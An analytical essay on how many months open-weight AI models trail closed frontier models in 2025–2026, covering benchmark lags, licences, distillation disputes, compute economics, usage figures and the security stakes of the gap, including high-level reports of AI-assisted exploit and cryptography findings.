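OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released on 5 August 2025, was the strongest American open-weight model at the time. Willison (2025) quoted Artificial Analysis' finding that it beat o3-mini but trailed o3, o4-mini, R1-0528 and Qwen3-235B. It scores 140.8 on the ECI, so the first closed model at its level was probably the full o1, released 231 days earlier. On the same day, Qwen3-235B was 111 days behind o3. The estimate for gpt-oss-120b is rough because the 90% interval for its score runs from 135.3 to 148.0.

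On 3 December 2026 the leading American open-weight model was Amazon Ergo, released two days earlier. It scored 323 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, a level that Claude Fable 5 had reached 177 days before, according to Raschka. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 and was 93 days behind.

The 84-day difference is the time between the releases of two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. Ergo's lag behind the Chinese models can also be estimated directly. Kimi K3 only matched GPT-5.5, which scored below Fable 5, so Ergo scored higher than K3 and lower than K3.1 Pro. If K3 was the best Chinese open-weight model on that index when Moonshot published its weights, a Chinese model first reached Ergo's level between 27 July and 4 November, and Ergo was 27 to 127 days behind.

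Few independent scores cover the other Western models. Amazon (2026) published a comparison that takes all its scores for two tests of professional work, AutomationBench-AA and Briefcase-AA, from independent leaderboards. Amazon ran most of the Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests itself. It also ran all of AI SWE, a set of software tasks from its own businesses that it kept out of training.

| Model | Country | AutomationBench-AA | Briefcase-AA (rating) | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | AI SWE |
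|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 73.3 | 1,672 | 63.3 | 58.6 |
| Amazon Ergo | US | 70.0 | 1,615 | 46.2 | 65.4 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | 62.2 | 1,498 | 36.9 | 44.3 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 57.8 | 1,347 | 30.1 | 39.4 |
| Muse Spark Open | US | 49.7 | 1,281 | 5.1 | 28.1 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | 45.6 | 1,527 | 12.9 | 51.3 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | US | 3.0 | 879 | 0.0 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed, April 2026) | US | 47.3 | 1,135 | 13.1 | 55.3 |
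| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed, September 2026) | US | 69.5 | 1,797 | 65.2 | 85.3 |

K3.1 Pro beat Ergo on eight of the nine public benchmarks in Amazon's comparison, but Ergo won on all three of Amazon's internal benchmarks. Moonshot may have tuned K3.1 Pro to public tests, or Amazon may have built Ergo for the kind of work it does, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

Comparing GLM-5.3 with GPT-5.5 is more useful because Amazon made neither. They scored 69.5% and 69.2% on DeepSWE, a public programming test, but GPT-5.5, the closed model, led by 11 points on AI SWE. That gap fits open-weight models' longer lag on private benchmarks, though the tests also differ in content.

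The performance of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra depended heavily on the test. When it came out, it was the highest-scoring American open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, according to *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big*, but it solved almost nothing on the harder tests in Amazon's table.

Three other models are harder to place. Google's Gemma 4 31B, from April 2026, has no score in Epoch AI's table. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Thinking Machines Lab's original Inkling scored about 23 points below GLM-5.2. The largest model in *K2-Horizon*, which comes from Abu Dhabi and is neither Chinese nor Western, scored about 8 points below GLM-5.2. In its developers' own comparison with Inkling, Nemotron 3 Ultra, GLM-5.2 and MiniMax M3, it came first or second on most programming and agentic tests, which puts it near the Chinese leaders of June 2026 for those tasks, but it lagged in expert-level science.

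### Meta's turn to closed models and back

Meta had the leading open-weight models in 2024 but then lost its lead. It released Llama 4 in April 2025 to a poor reception, partly because the version that ranked near the top of Chatbot Arena was an experimental one, tuned for conversation, that people could not download. Meta never published the weights of the largest Llama 4 model, Behemoth. After falling behind OpenAI and Anthropic, Meta turned to closed models, according to The Indian Express' *Meta launches Muse Glimmer* (2026).

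Meta released Muse Spark, the first of the new models, on 8 April 2026. The company described it as "not suitable for open sourcing", according to *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026), an article by the software-industry analysts RedMonk. Muse Spark has 155.1 in Epoch AI's May scores, about five points more than GLM-5.1, which had taken the open-weight lead a day before Muse Spark's release. Claude Opus 4.6, one of the first closed models at Muse Spark's level, was 62 days older. The first closed model to reach GLM-5.1's level was five to eight months older than GLM-5.1, depending on the edition of Epoch AI's scores. If Meta had published Muse Spark's weights, the open-weight lag would have shrunk by at least two and a half months in a day.

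On 10 August Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from a larger one. Meta compressed it from more than 55 gigabytes to under 20, small enough for a single consumer graphics card. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called it the highest-performing model of its size, according to Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model*, but in *K2-Horizon*'s comparison Alibaba's slightly smaller Qwen3.8 27B scored 28 points higher than Glimmer on Terminal-Bench 2.1. Glimmer did better on factual recall.

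Glimmer did not change the lag between the best open-weight and closed models, but Meta released it with a promise to open its latest large model too. Meta did so 66 days later with *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). The model has 816 billion parameters and runs on two Apple desktop computers. In Amazon's December comparison, it trailed K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4 on all four tests in the table above. Meta could have published the best open-weight model in the world in April, but no longer could by October.

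### Two different questions

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones often match estimates of how far China trails the United States, because the best Chinese models are usually open and the best American ones are closed. The table separates the two comparisons using ECI scores for late April 2026. Each cell gives a leading model of its kind.

| | Closed | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|
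| United States | GPT-5.5 Pro, 159.4 | gpt-oss-120b, 140.8 |
| China | Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, 150.2 | Kimi K2.6, 151.6 |

The American open-weight model scored almost 19 points below the American closed one, partly because it was more than eight months old. The Chinese open-weight model scored slightly higher than its closed counterpart.

Alibaba is the best test of whether Chinese companies keep their strongest models closed, because it long sold its largest Qwen models, the Max versions, only through its own services. On the ECI, these were no stronger than open-weight models. Qwen3-Max scored 144.9 in September 2025, slightly below the open Qwen3-235B from July. For one week in the spring of 2026, a closed Chinese model, Qwen 3.6 Plus, led every open-weight one by 0.9 points. All these differences are well within the margin of error, so including closed models would barely change an estimate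 of China's lag.

The May 2026 study of public and private benchmarks repeated its analysis with only Chinese open-weight models. The results were basically the same from July 2024 onward, when Meta released Llama 3.1, so Western open-weight models have hardly affected the measured lag since then. Before July 2024, the Chinese-only lag was notably longer.

If Moonshot and the other Chinese developers had stopped publishing weights, the open-weight lag on 3 December would have been 177 days instead of 93, even though developers could still build the same models. A ban on Chinese models would have the same effect for American companies that want to run models themselves. RedMonk reports that White House officials suggested such a ban in late July 2026, less than a week after Kimi K3 came out, and that 235 companies had signed a letter against restrictions on open models within about a week.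 In November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a narrower restriction. It would limit new uses of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive areas such as critical infrastructure unless independently evaluated safeguards were in place, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

### Why Chinese developers lead

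The best-supported explanation is that American companies could publish stronger models but choose not to. Muse Spark is one example. Another is o3, which OpenAI had been selling for almost four months when it published the weaker gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google earn money by selling access to models that nobody else can host. According to RedMonk, some American developers also fear that rivals will train on published models.

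A second explanation is that publishing weights helps sell something else. RedMonk gives Alibaba's cloud business and Nvidia's chips as examples. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, said of open-weight models at the company's conference in late 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." A year later Amazon released Ergo's weights for free, and it also sells Ergo as a service running on its own Trainium chips. Amazon says customers had asked for an American open-weight model. This explanation fits Alibaba better than DeepSeek and Moonshot, which have no large cloud or chip business. RedMonk considers the economics of such start-ups especially uncertain.

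State support could fill that gap. RedMonk says the Chinese state helps subsidise Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai through funds such as the $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund. It doesn't say how much each company received, so the size of the effect is unknown. Subsidies could equally pay for closed models, so they explain how Chinese companies can afford to publish weights better than why they do it.

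Zuckerberg offers a different reason, that American developers face many more restrictions on their training data than foreign ones do. This can't be the main reason, because companies under the same law make the closed American models that lead every index. It might still matter for open-weight models if publishing the weights exposes a developer to more legal risk. But Zuckerberg has an interest in looser rules, and neither news report on his remarks includes evidence for his claim.

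### Tighter licences and longer waits

Anyone can download all the models in the table below, but companies increasingly need permission to host the largest ones for other people.

| Model | Licence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's models | MIT or similar | No revenue limit |
| Qwen3.8 27B, Muse Glimmer, K2-Horizon | Apache 2.0 | No revenue limit |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | OpenMDW-1.1 | Weights, data and code freely available |
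| Amazon Ergo | Amazon's own | Free, subject to an acceptable use policy |
| Qwen 3.8-Max, 2.4 trillion parameters | Source-available | Restricts commercial use |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot's own | Hosts with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate agreement |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta's own | Hosts with annual revenue above $20 million need a separate licence |

Financial Express' *Meta Muse Spark Open is trending on social media* gives the terms for Meta's model, and Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives those for Moonshot's. Moonshot also requires products with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, to display the model's name. RedMonk says K3's licence was already more restrictive than K2's. Alibaba, by contrast, became more open by publishing its previously closed Max model, though with restrictions.

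The revenue clauses stop large cloud companies from freely selling a developer's model in competition with the developer. They could affect prices, because hosting companies normally compete to offer the same open-weight model more cheaply.

Chinese developers have also begun to delay releasing their weights. Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 with open weights on 20 April 2026, but customers could use K3 for 11 days, and K3.1 Pro for 12, before the weights were released. RedMonk says a delay of 10 to 14 days is typical for Chinese models, while American models frequently take a hundred days or more, if their weights are released at all. The American estimate fits Meta better than OpenAI or Amazon, which released gpt-oss-120b and Ergo on the day they announced them. K3.1 Pro was 52 days behind Fable 5.1 counting from its launch on 23 October, and 64 days behind counting from the release of its weights.

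Moonshot also held back some of K3.1 Pro's ability by removing cybersecurity data from its training to limit misuse, according to Metro Libre. It reported that the released model solved 81% of the problems on one security test, compared with 90.5% for an unrestricted version. Part of open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity may therefore now be deliberate.

### How much people use them

Estimates of usage vary even more than estimates of the lag. RedMonk cites a report that Chinese models' share of enterprise tokens rose from 4.5% in early 2025 to 63% in the summer of 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. @IT (2026) traces the figure to the Swiss Institute of Artificial Intelligence and dates the peak to the first week of July. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, because its main attraction is easy switching between models. A company that uses only Claude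 or GPT can buy directly from the developer. One week's traffic can also reflect a free trial or a few very large users.

Mozilla's figures are much lower. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* quotes Mozilla's finding that open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. At those shares, a closed model earns about six times as much per token as an open one. The revenue figure leaves out companies that run downloaded weights on their own machines, since they don't pay for tokens, and their use is hard to count.

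Downloads and copies are also imperfect measures of use. theCUBE Research cites reports of more than 151,000 repositories derived from Qwen models, 4.7 times as many as from Llama. That is good evidence that developers now build on Alibaba's models more often than on Meta's, but it counts a widely used product the same as a compressed copy that nobody ever ran.

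## How long a frontier lead lasts

On composite indexes, a closed developer's lead over other closed developers usually lasts between a few weeks and a few months. Its lead over open-weight developers lasts about twice as long. A developer may also have an unreleased model that is better than anything it sells, and outsiders can seldom measure that lead.

### Leads among closed developers

GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) for about a year. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports an analysis by Jaeho Lee of Epoch AI, who found that o1 had the second-longest lead, at just over three months. The lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus ended GPT-4's run in February 2024. The median lead lasted about seven weeks.

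The release dates in Epoch AI's September 2026 table give the same median, 48 days. But in eight of the 17 changes, OpenAI replaced one of its own models. Counted by company, the lead lasts much longer. OpenAI led for runs of 200, 216 and 180 days, and held the top score on 73% of the days between 29 February 2024 and 1 September 2026. Google's two turns lasted 16 and 23 days. Some changes are also too small to mean much. GPT-5 Pro displaced GPT-5 by 0.3 points, but its 90% interval is 3.6 points wide.

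The table below shows how many days passed before another company's closed model, and then an open-weight model, matched or beat each of six OpenAI records, based on the September scores.

| OpenAI record | First closed model from another company | Days | First open-weight model | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini, 12 Sept 2024 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 165 | DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| o1, 17 Dec 2024 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 104 | Qwen3-235B, July version | 220 |
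| o3, 16 April 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 216 | Kimi K2.5 | 286 |
| GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 103 | GLM-5.1 | 243 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro, 11 Dec 2025 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 126 | Kimi K3 | 228 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 96 | None by 1 Sept 2026 | More than 180 |

The median lead lasts a little under four months over closed rivals and about seven and a half months over open-weight developers. No open-weight model has matched GPT-5.4 Pro yet, but the open-weight median will be the same no matter when one does. Both medians would be lower if near-ties counted as matches. For instance, Claude Opus 4.6 fell 0.09 points short of GPT-5.2 Pro after 56 days.

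In the first row, DeepSeek matched OpenAI's first reasoning models five weeks before any closed American rival did, at least on this index. That had not happened with GPT-4 and did not happen again with the later records, which helps explain why January 2025 felt like a break in the pattern.

### Models that nobody can buy

Raschka adds that developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. In the autumn of 2026 there was good evidence that developers had capable unreleased models. OpenAI published more than 300 mathematics results in October and credited them to an internal model, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s Math Breakthroughs Rattle Cryptography Leaders*. On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on encryption produced with unreleased Claude models, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic says it found a theoretical way to crack encryption*. These results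 can't be converted into a lead in months, because neither company has published composite scores for the models involved.

In mid-July, the blogger scaling01 argued that Kimi K3 had only seemed to catch up. The blogger presumed that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 had finished training, suspected that legal uncertainty was delaying them, and predicted that nobody would talk of catching up once they were out. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and Kimi K3.1 Pro matched it on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index 64 days later. If Fable 5.1 had finished training by mid-July, the lag was about 110 days instead of 64, less however long K3.1 Pro was finished before its release. The hidden lead may well have been real, but on this index it amounted to weeks, and Moonshot closed the gap in one release.

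Closed developers may be holding back more than before. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said around the start of December that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to tighten security and safety, according to The Standard's *AI math breakthroughs raise fears of cracking encryption*. Delaying training shortens a developer's lead, whereas delaying the release of a finished model only makes the lead look shorter.

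### What a few months are worth

The earlier formula for time horizons also works in reverse. If closed horizons double every $T$ months, a lag of $L$ months gives this ratio of task lengths:

$$\frac{H_{\text{closed}}}{H_{\text{open}}}=2^{L/T}$$

For software engineering, scaling01 puts the doubling time at about four months. Mozilla's September 2026 fit for closed models was slower, at 5.5 months.

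| Lag | Ratio of task lengths if horizons double every 4 months | If they double every 5.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 4 months | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| 6 months | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| 8 months | 4.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 months | 5.7 | 3.5 |

At the faster rate, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 93-day lag on 3 December corresponds to a factor of 1.7 and Amazon Ergo's 177-day lag to a factor of 2.7. These factors are converted from the lags rather than measured directly, and they assume that a lag on a general index carries over to long software tasks, where open-weight models have tended to do worse.

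If open-weight models stay a fixed number of months behind while task lengths keep doubling, the gap in task length grows. Suppose closed models succeed half the time on 16-hour tasks and open-weight models on 8-hour tasks. If both lengths double every four months, they reach 128 and 64 hours after a year. Closed models still handle tasks twice as long, but the gap has grown from 8 hours to 64.

How much the lead matters depends on the work. A company whose jobs take a programmer two hours gains less from each further doubling in the length of task models can complete, because both open-weight and closed models will eventually handle such jobs reliably. Someone who wants a model to run a month-long project can't use an open-weight model for it until it catches up.

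Epoch AI compares its 8-point average gap for early 2026 to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

### Why the followers stay close

Open-weight developers ought to be further behind, given how little computing power they have. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (April 2026). The essay discusses whether a poorer developer can make up for having less compute by having better ideas, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' models.

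Better ideas seem to be the weakest explanation for how open-weight models caught up. DeepSeek invented GRPO with limited resources, but AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, so richer companies can test more ideas at larger scale. They can also offer higher salaries. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for purchasing power. OpenAI and Google, which both have plenty of compute, developed modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models.

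Copying an advance is easier than making it first, partly because the copier already knows it can be done. Once OpenAI had shown that reasoning models worked, several developers produced their own within months. Epoch AI's researchers estimate that R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ operations to train, and speculate that o1 took $4\times10^{25}$. Similarly, a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, using limited public information.

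Even a follower who learned everything on release day would need to train a model, which might take three months. R1's 130-day lag would then have left DeepSeek very little time to work out the method, though it may have started before September 2024. MiniMax and Zhipu still spend much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so they have not been able to skip the research by using published methods. The leaders can also learn from the followers' papers.

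Shayne Longpre, who studies AI policy at MIT and is quoted in Fast Company Middle East, thinks closed developers' advantage is also shrinking because much of the progress now comes after a model's release, through more reinforcement learning, fine-tuning or thinking time. A follower can afford those steps more easily than a new base model. Z.ai took this approach with GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2.

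### How a tenfold handicap becomes a few months

A simple calculation connects compute to the lag. Say the leader has $r$ times the follower's budget, the cost of training a model of fixed ability falls by a factor of $k$ each year, and the follower's budget grows by a factor of $g$ each year. If training on the leader's outputs saves the follower a factor of $s$, the follower can afford the leader's current level after

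$$L=\frac{\ln(r/s)}{\ln(kg)}\ \text{years}$$

Amodei guessed in early 2025 that $k$ was about 4. Take $r=10$ from Epoch AI's comparison and an invented $g=3$.

| Compute ratio $r$ | Saving from the leader's outputs $s$ | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | None | 11 months |
| 10 | 2 | 8 months |
| 10 | 4 | 4 months |
| 20 | 4 | 8 months |

The inputs are too uncertain for the match with published estimates to count as confirmation, and Epoch AI's ratio covers all spending on compute, not single training runs. But whatever the exact numbers, the lag grows with the logarithm of the spending ratio. A developer with a tenth of the money can therefore be months behind rather than years, and doubling the ratio adds only about three months.

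Epoch AI thinks the gap between Chinese and American developers is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of making chips in China, while American companies are building data centres that each hold millions of chips. Tang Jie, who heads Zhipu, has said that the gap may be widening. Closed developers can also run more copies of better models to speed up their research. Epoch AI considers that effect barely noticeable so far but expects it to grow.

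The record since 2023 is consistent with a stable lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average and never by less than four months. Kimi K3, which came out after both analyses, was still just over four months behind on the ECI at launch. Moonshot's results on the Progress Index are the main evidence that the lag has since fallen below four months.

### Distillation

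Followers have an advantage that leaders lack because they can train on a stronger model's outputs, and in 2026 this practice became a political complaint. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. DeepSeek's 2025 denial concerned R1, so it does not cover this newer accusation. In July Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of building K3 with the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable, according to The Decoder. He also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia GB300 chips, which US export controls cover.

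Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 on 16 July, 37 days later. That is too short a time to pretrain a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, so Fable's outputs could only have affected the last stages of K3's training, though they could still have mattered there. Epoch AI notes that about 4 billion tokens are enough to pass on R1's abilities to another model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Nathan Lambert thought a dataset of that size could meaningfully improve a model's later training.

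Such quantities are small compared with ordinary traffic. Based on figures from Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI's API handled about 20 trillion tokens a day at the end of March 2026. If Anthropic's traffic was roughly similar, 100 billion tokens would be about half a percent of one day's volume, which a company would struggle to spot by volume alone.

Epoch AI's weak guess is that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold, but by less than the full tenfold. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, the saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA and several orders of magnitude on MATH. Epoch AI finds that difference suspicious and prefers broader comparisons. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but its training combined distillation with other improvements, so sixfold is an upper limit on the saving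 from distillation. Voters chose GPT-5 over the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini is 4.1 points lower on the ECI, or three and a half months behind at the frontier's current pace.

Distillation has limits that more data won't remove. Small models lose much of what the teacher can do, and distilled models may do better on particular benchmarks than in general use. Lambert also points out that strong reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which the model learns from its own attempts, so a follower still has to build a system for that. A follower can only learn from models it can access, which gives closed developers a reason to limit their best models to selected customers.

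scaling01 tried to date the start of large-scale distillation by looking for the point where Chinese scores began to rise unnaturally fast. Since some time between August and October 2025, Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index. The blogger doesn't put much weight on this, and rightly. Followers improve faster anyway when the direction is known, and the comparison picks out Moonshot and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that improved most. The evidence supports the view that distillation contributed something. It doesn't support the stronger claim that Chinese developers would otherwise have fallen far behind.

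### A forecast, checked

In the same July post scaling01 forecast when two Chinese companies would reach the level of Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that selected customers had been using since 7 April. The forecast came from extending each company's trend on the ECI:

| Company | Expected date | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 23 December 2026 | 7 November 2026 to 22 February 2027 |
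| Z.ai | 31 December 2026 | 24 October 2026 to 21 April 2027 |

Moonshot launched K3.1 Pro on 23 October. Epoch AI's latest ECI scores, from September, predate it, so the nearest check is the Progress Index. Claude Fable 5 can stand in for Mythos Preview, because its ECI score of 162.5 is close to the blogger's estimate of 161 for Mythos. On the Progress Index, Raschka found K3.1 Pro level with Fable 5.1 and therefore ahead of Fable 5. By that test, Moonshot reached Mythos Preview's level two months before the expected date and two weeks before the start of the interval.

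This doesn't quite make the forecast wrong, since Kimi models look better on the Progress Index than on the ECI. K3 matched GPT-5.5 on the Progress Index but scored 1.3 points below it on the ECI. If K3.1 Pro is also 1.3 points below Fable 5.1 on the ECI, and Fable 5.1 scores at least as high as Fable 5, then K3.1 Pro would score about 161, almost exactly the threshold. On that estimate, the forecast was about right, or a month or two slow.

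The forecast probably ran late because the blogger had to compute a preliminary score for K3 from the results published by then. That score was 155.5, while Epoch AI's own is 157.3. At Moonshot's long-run pace of 13.8 points a year, a line from Epoch AI's score reaches 161 on about 21 October, two days before K3.1 Pro's launch. The target of 161 is a bigger weakness. Anthropic published only its own version of the index for Mythos Preview, so 161 is a conversion, with a 90% interval from 158 to 166. Moonshot would take seven months to gain those 8 points at the same pace, which is twice the width of the forecast's interval for the date.

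Z.ai's date is still open. In Amazon's December comparison, GLM-5.3 trailed K3.1 Pro on all four tests in the earlier table, so Z.ai would need a new model to meet it.

The post separately projected that Moonshot would overtake Anthropic on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2027. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro was still 31 points behind Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on the related Progress Index. For that projection to hold, Moonshot would need another large release within three months, and Anthropic would have to make no progress.

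Even if K3.1 Pro matches Mythos Preview on a general index, it may not match it in cybersecurity, where Mythos Preview stood out, because Moonshot kept cybersecurity data out of K3.1 Pro's training.

### Revenue and usage

Closed developers have earned money despite their short lead. Cloutier and colleagues estimate that Anthropic has added more than $65 billion in annual recurring revenue since it made Claude Code generally available in May 2025. In the 15 months after that release, open-weight developers caught up with each of the closed models that began the agentic era.

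Part of the explanation is that even a short lead gives a company time to sell its model. On the Progress Index, no open-weight model matched Fable 5 until Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights, 148 days after Fable 5's release. Until then, customers who wanted that level of ability and their own choice of host had no model that offered both. By the time K3.1 Pro's weights came out, Anthropic was selling a better model than Fable 5.

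Open-weight developers have gained more in volume than in revenue. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models from Tencent, Xiaomi, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Z.ai held the top five places by weekly tokens on OpenRouter, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026), though OpenRouter's customers are not typical. Tencent, Xiaomi and MiniMax have never held the open-weight lead on the ECI, so their customers were presumably choosing on price. Axios similarly argues that most of the AI work companies do does not need the smartest model available.

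Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March. The comparison overstates Fireworks's relative size, because its figure is months more recent and OpenAI's leaves out ChatGPT. Even so, use of open-weight models is no longer marginal.

According to Cloutier and colleagues, investors fear that customers will stop paying extra for closed models if open ones stay close enough at a fraction of the cost. Epoch AI considers research spending the main reason that AI companies don't yet make a profit. A developer that copies avoids some of that spending, and a shorter lag leaves the original developer less time to earn its research money back. There is no sign in revenue figures up to August 2026 that this has hurt the leaders, but demand grew very fast in that period, which would hide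 a good deal of lost business.

### Time for defenders

AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can fix security weaknesses before anyone can download the same abilities. Developers can't withdraw weights once they publish them, and users can remove the safeguards, copy the weights and run them without monitoring.

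If AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months had held for Mythos Preview, an open-weight model would have matched its cyber abilities between early August and early November 2026. That probably didn't happen, since Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, well below the 76.2% that the leading American models averaged in July.

Attackers don't always need a frontier model, however. Browser developers often publish the code of a security fix before the update reaches users. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working one-click exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. This kind of attack depends on the delay between the published fix and the update, not on how far open models lag behind closed ones.

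The same issue came up with encryption in December. Raschka wrote that "today's cryptography announcements" had prompted his post of 3 December, but did not name them. The dates suggest he meant a series of statements made that week. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a method that in theory solves some of the mathematics behind two new encryption standards, which the US government backs as protection against quantum computers. According to The Standard, a review group of 21 cryptographers judged that the work "falls far short" of breaking the standards.

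Two days later the National Security Agency and two other US bodies disclosed that several AI companies had made discoveries affecting encryption already in use (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. Late the same day, eight technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, backed the government's call to upgrade encryption systems, Arab News reported in *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount*.

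The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the agencies expect these capabilities to come into widespread use, including by criminals and hostile states. Raschka's figure of 93 days is a poor guide to when that might happen, because it measures the gap to a model on sale, and the Claude models behind Anthropic's findings were not on sale. However, Anthropic's four papers are public, and anyone can build on a published method without a model that could have discovered it.

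One company's restraint delays a discovery only until another developer has a model capable of making it. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, recently told the company's researchers to stop using its models to attack encryption, The Standard reports, citing The Information. American and British officials aim to finish the move to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031, about four years away, while researchers' main estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in 2026 are all under a year.
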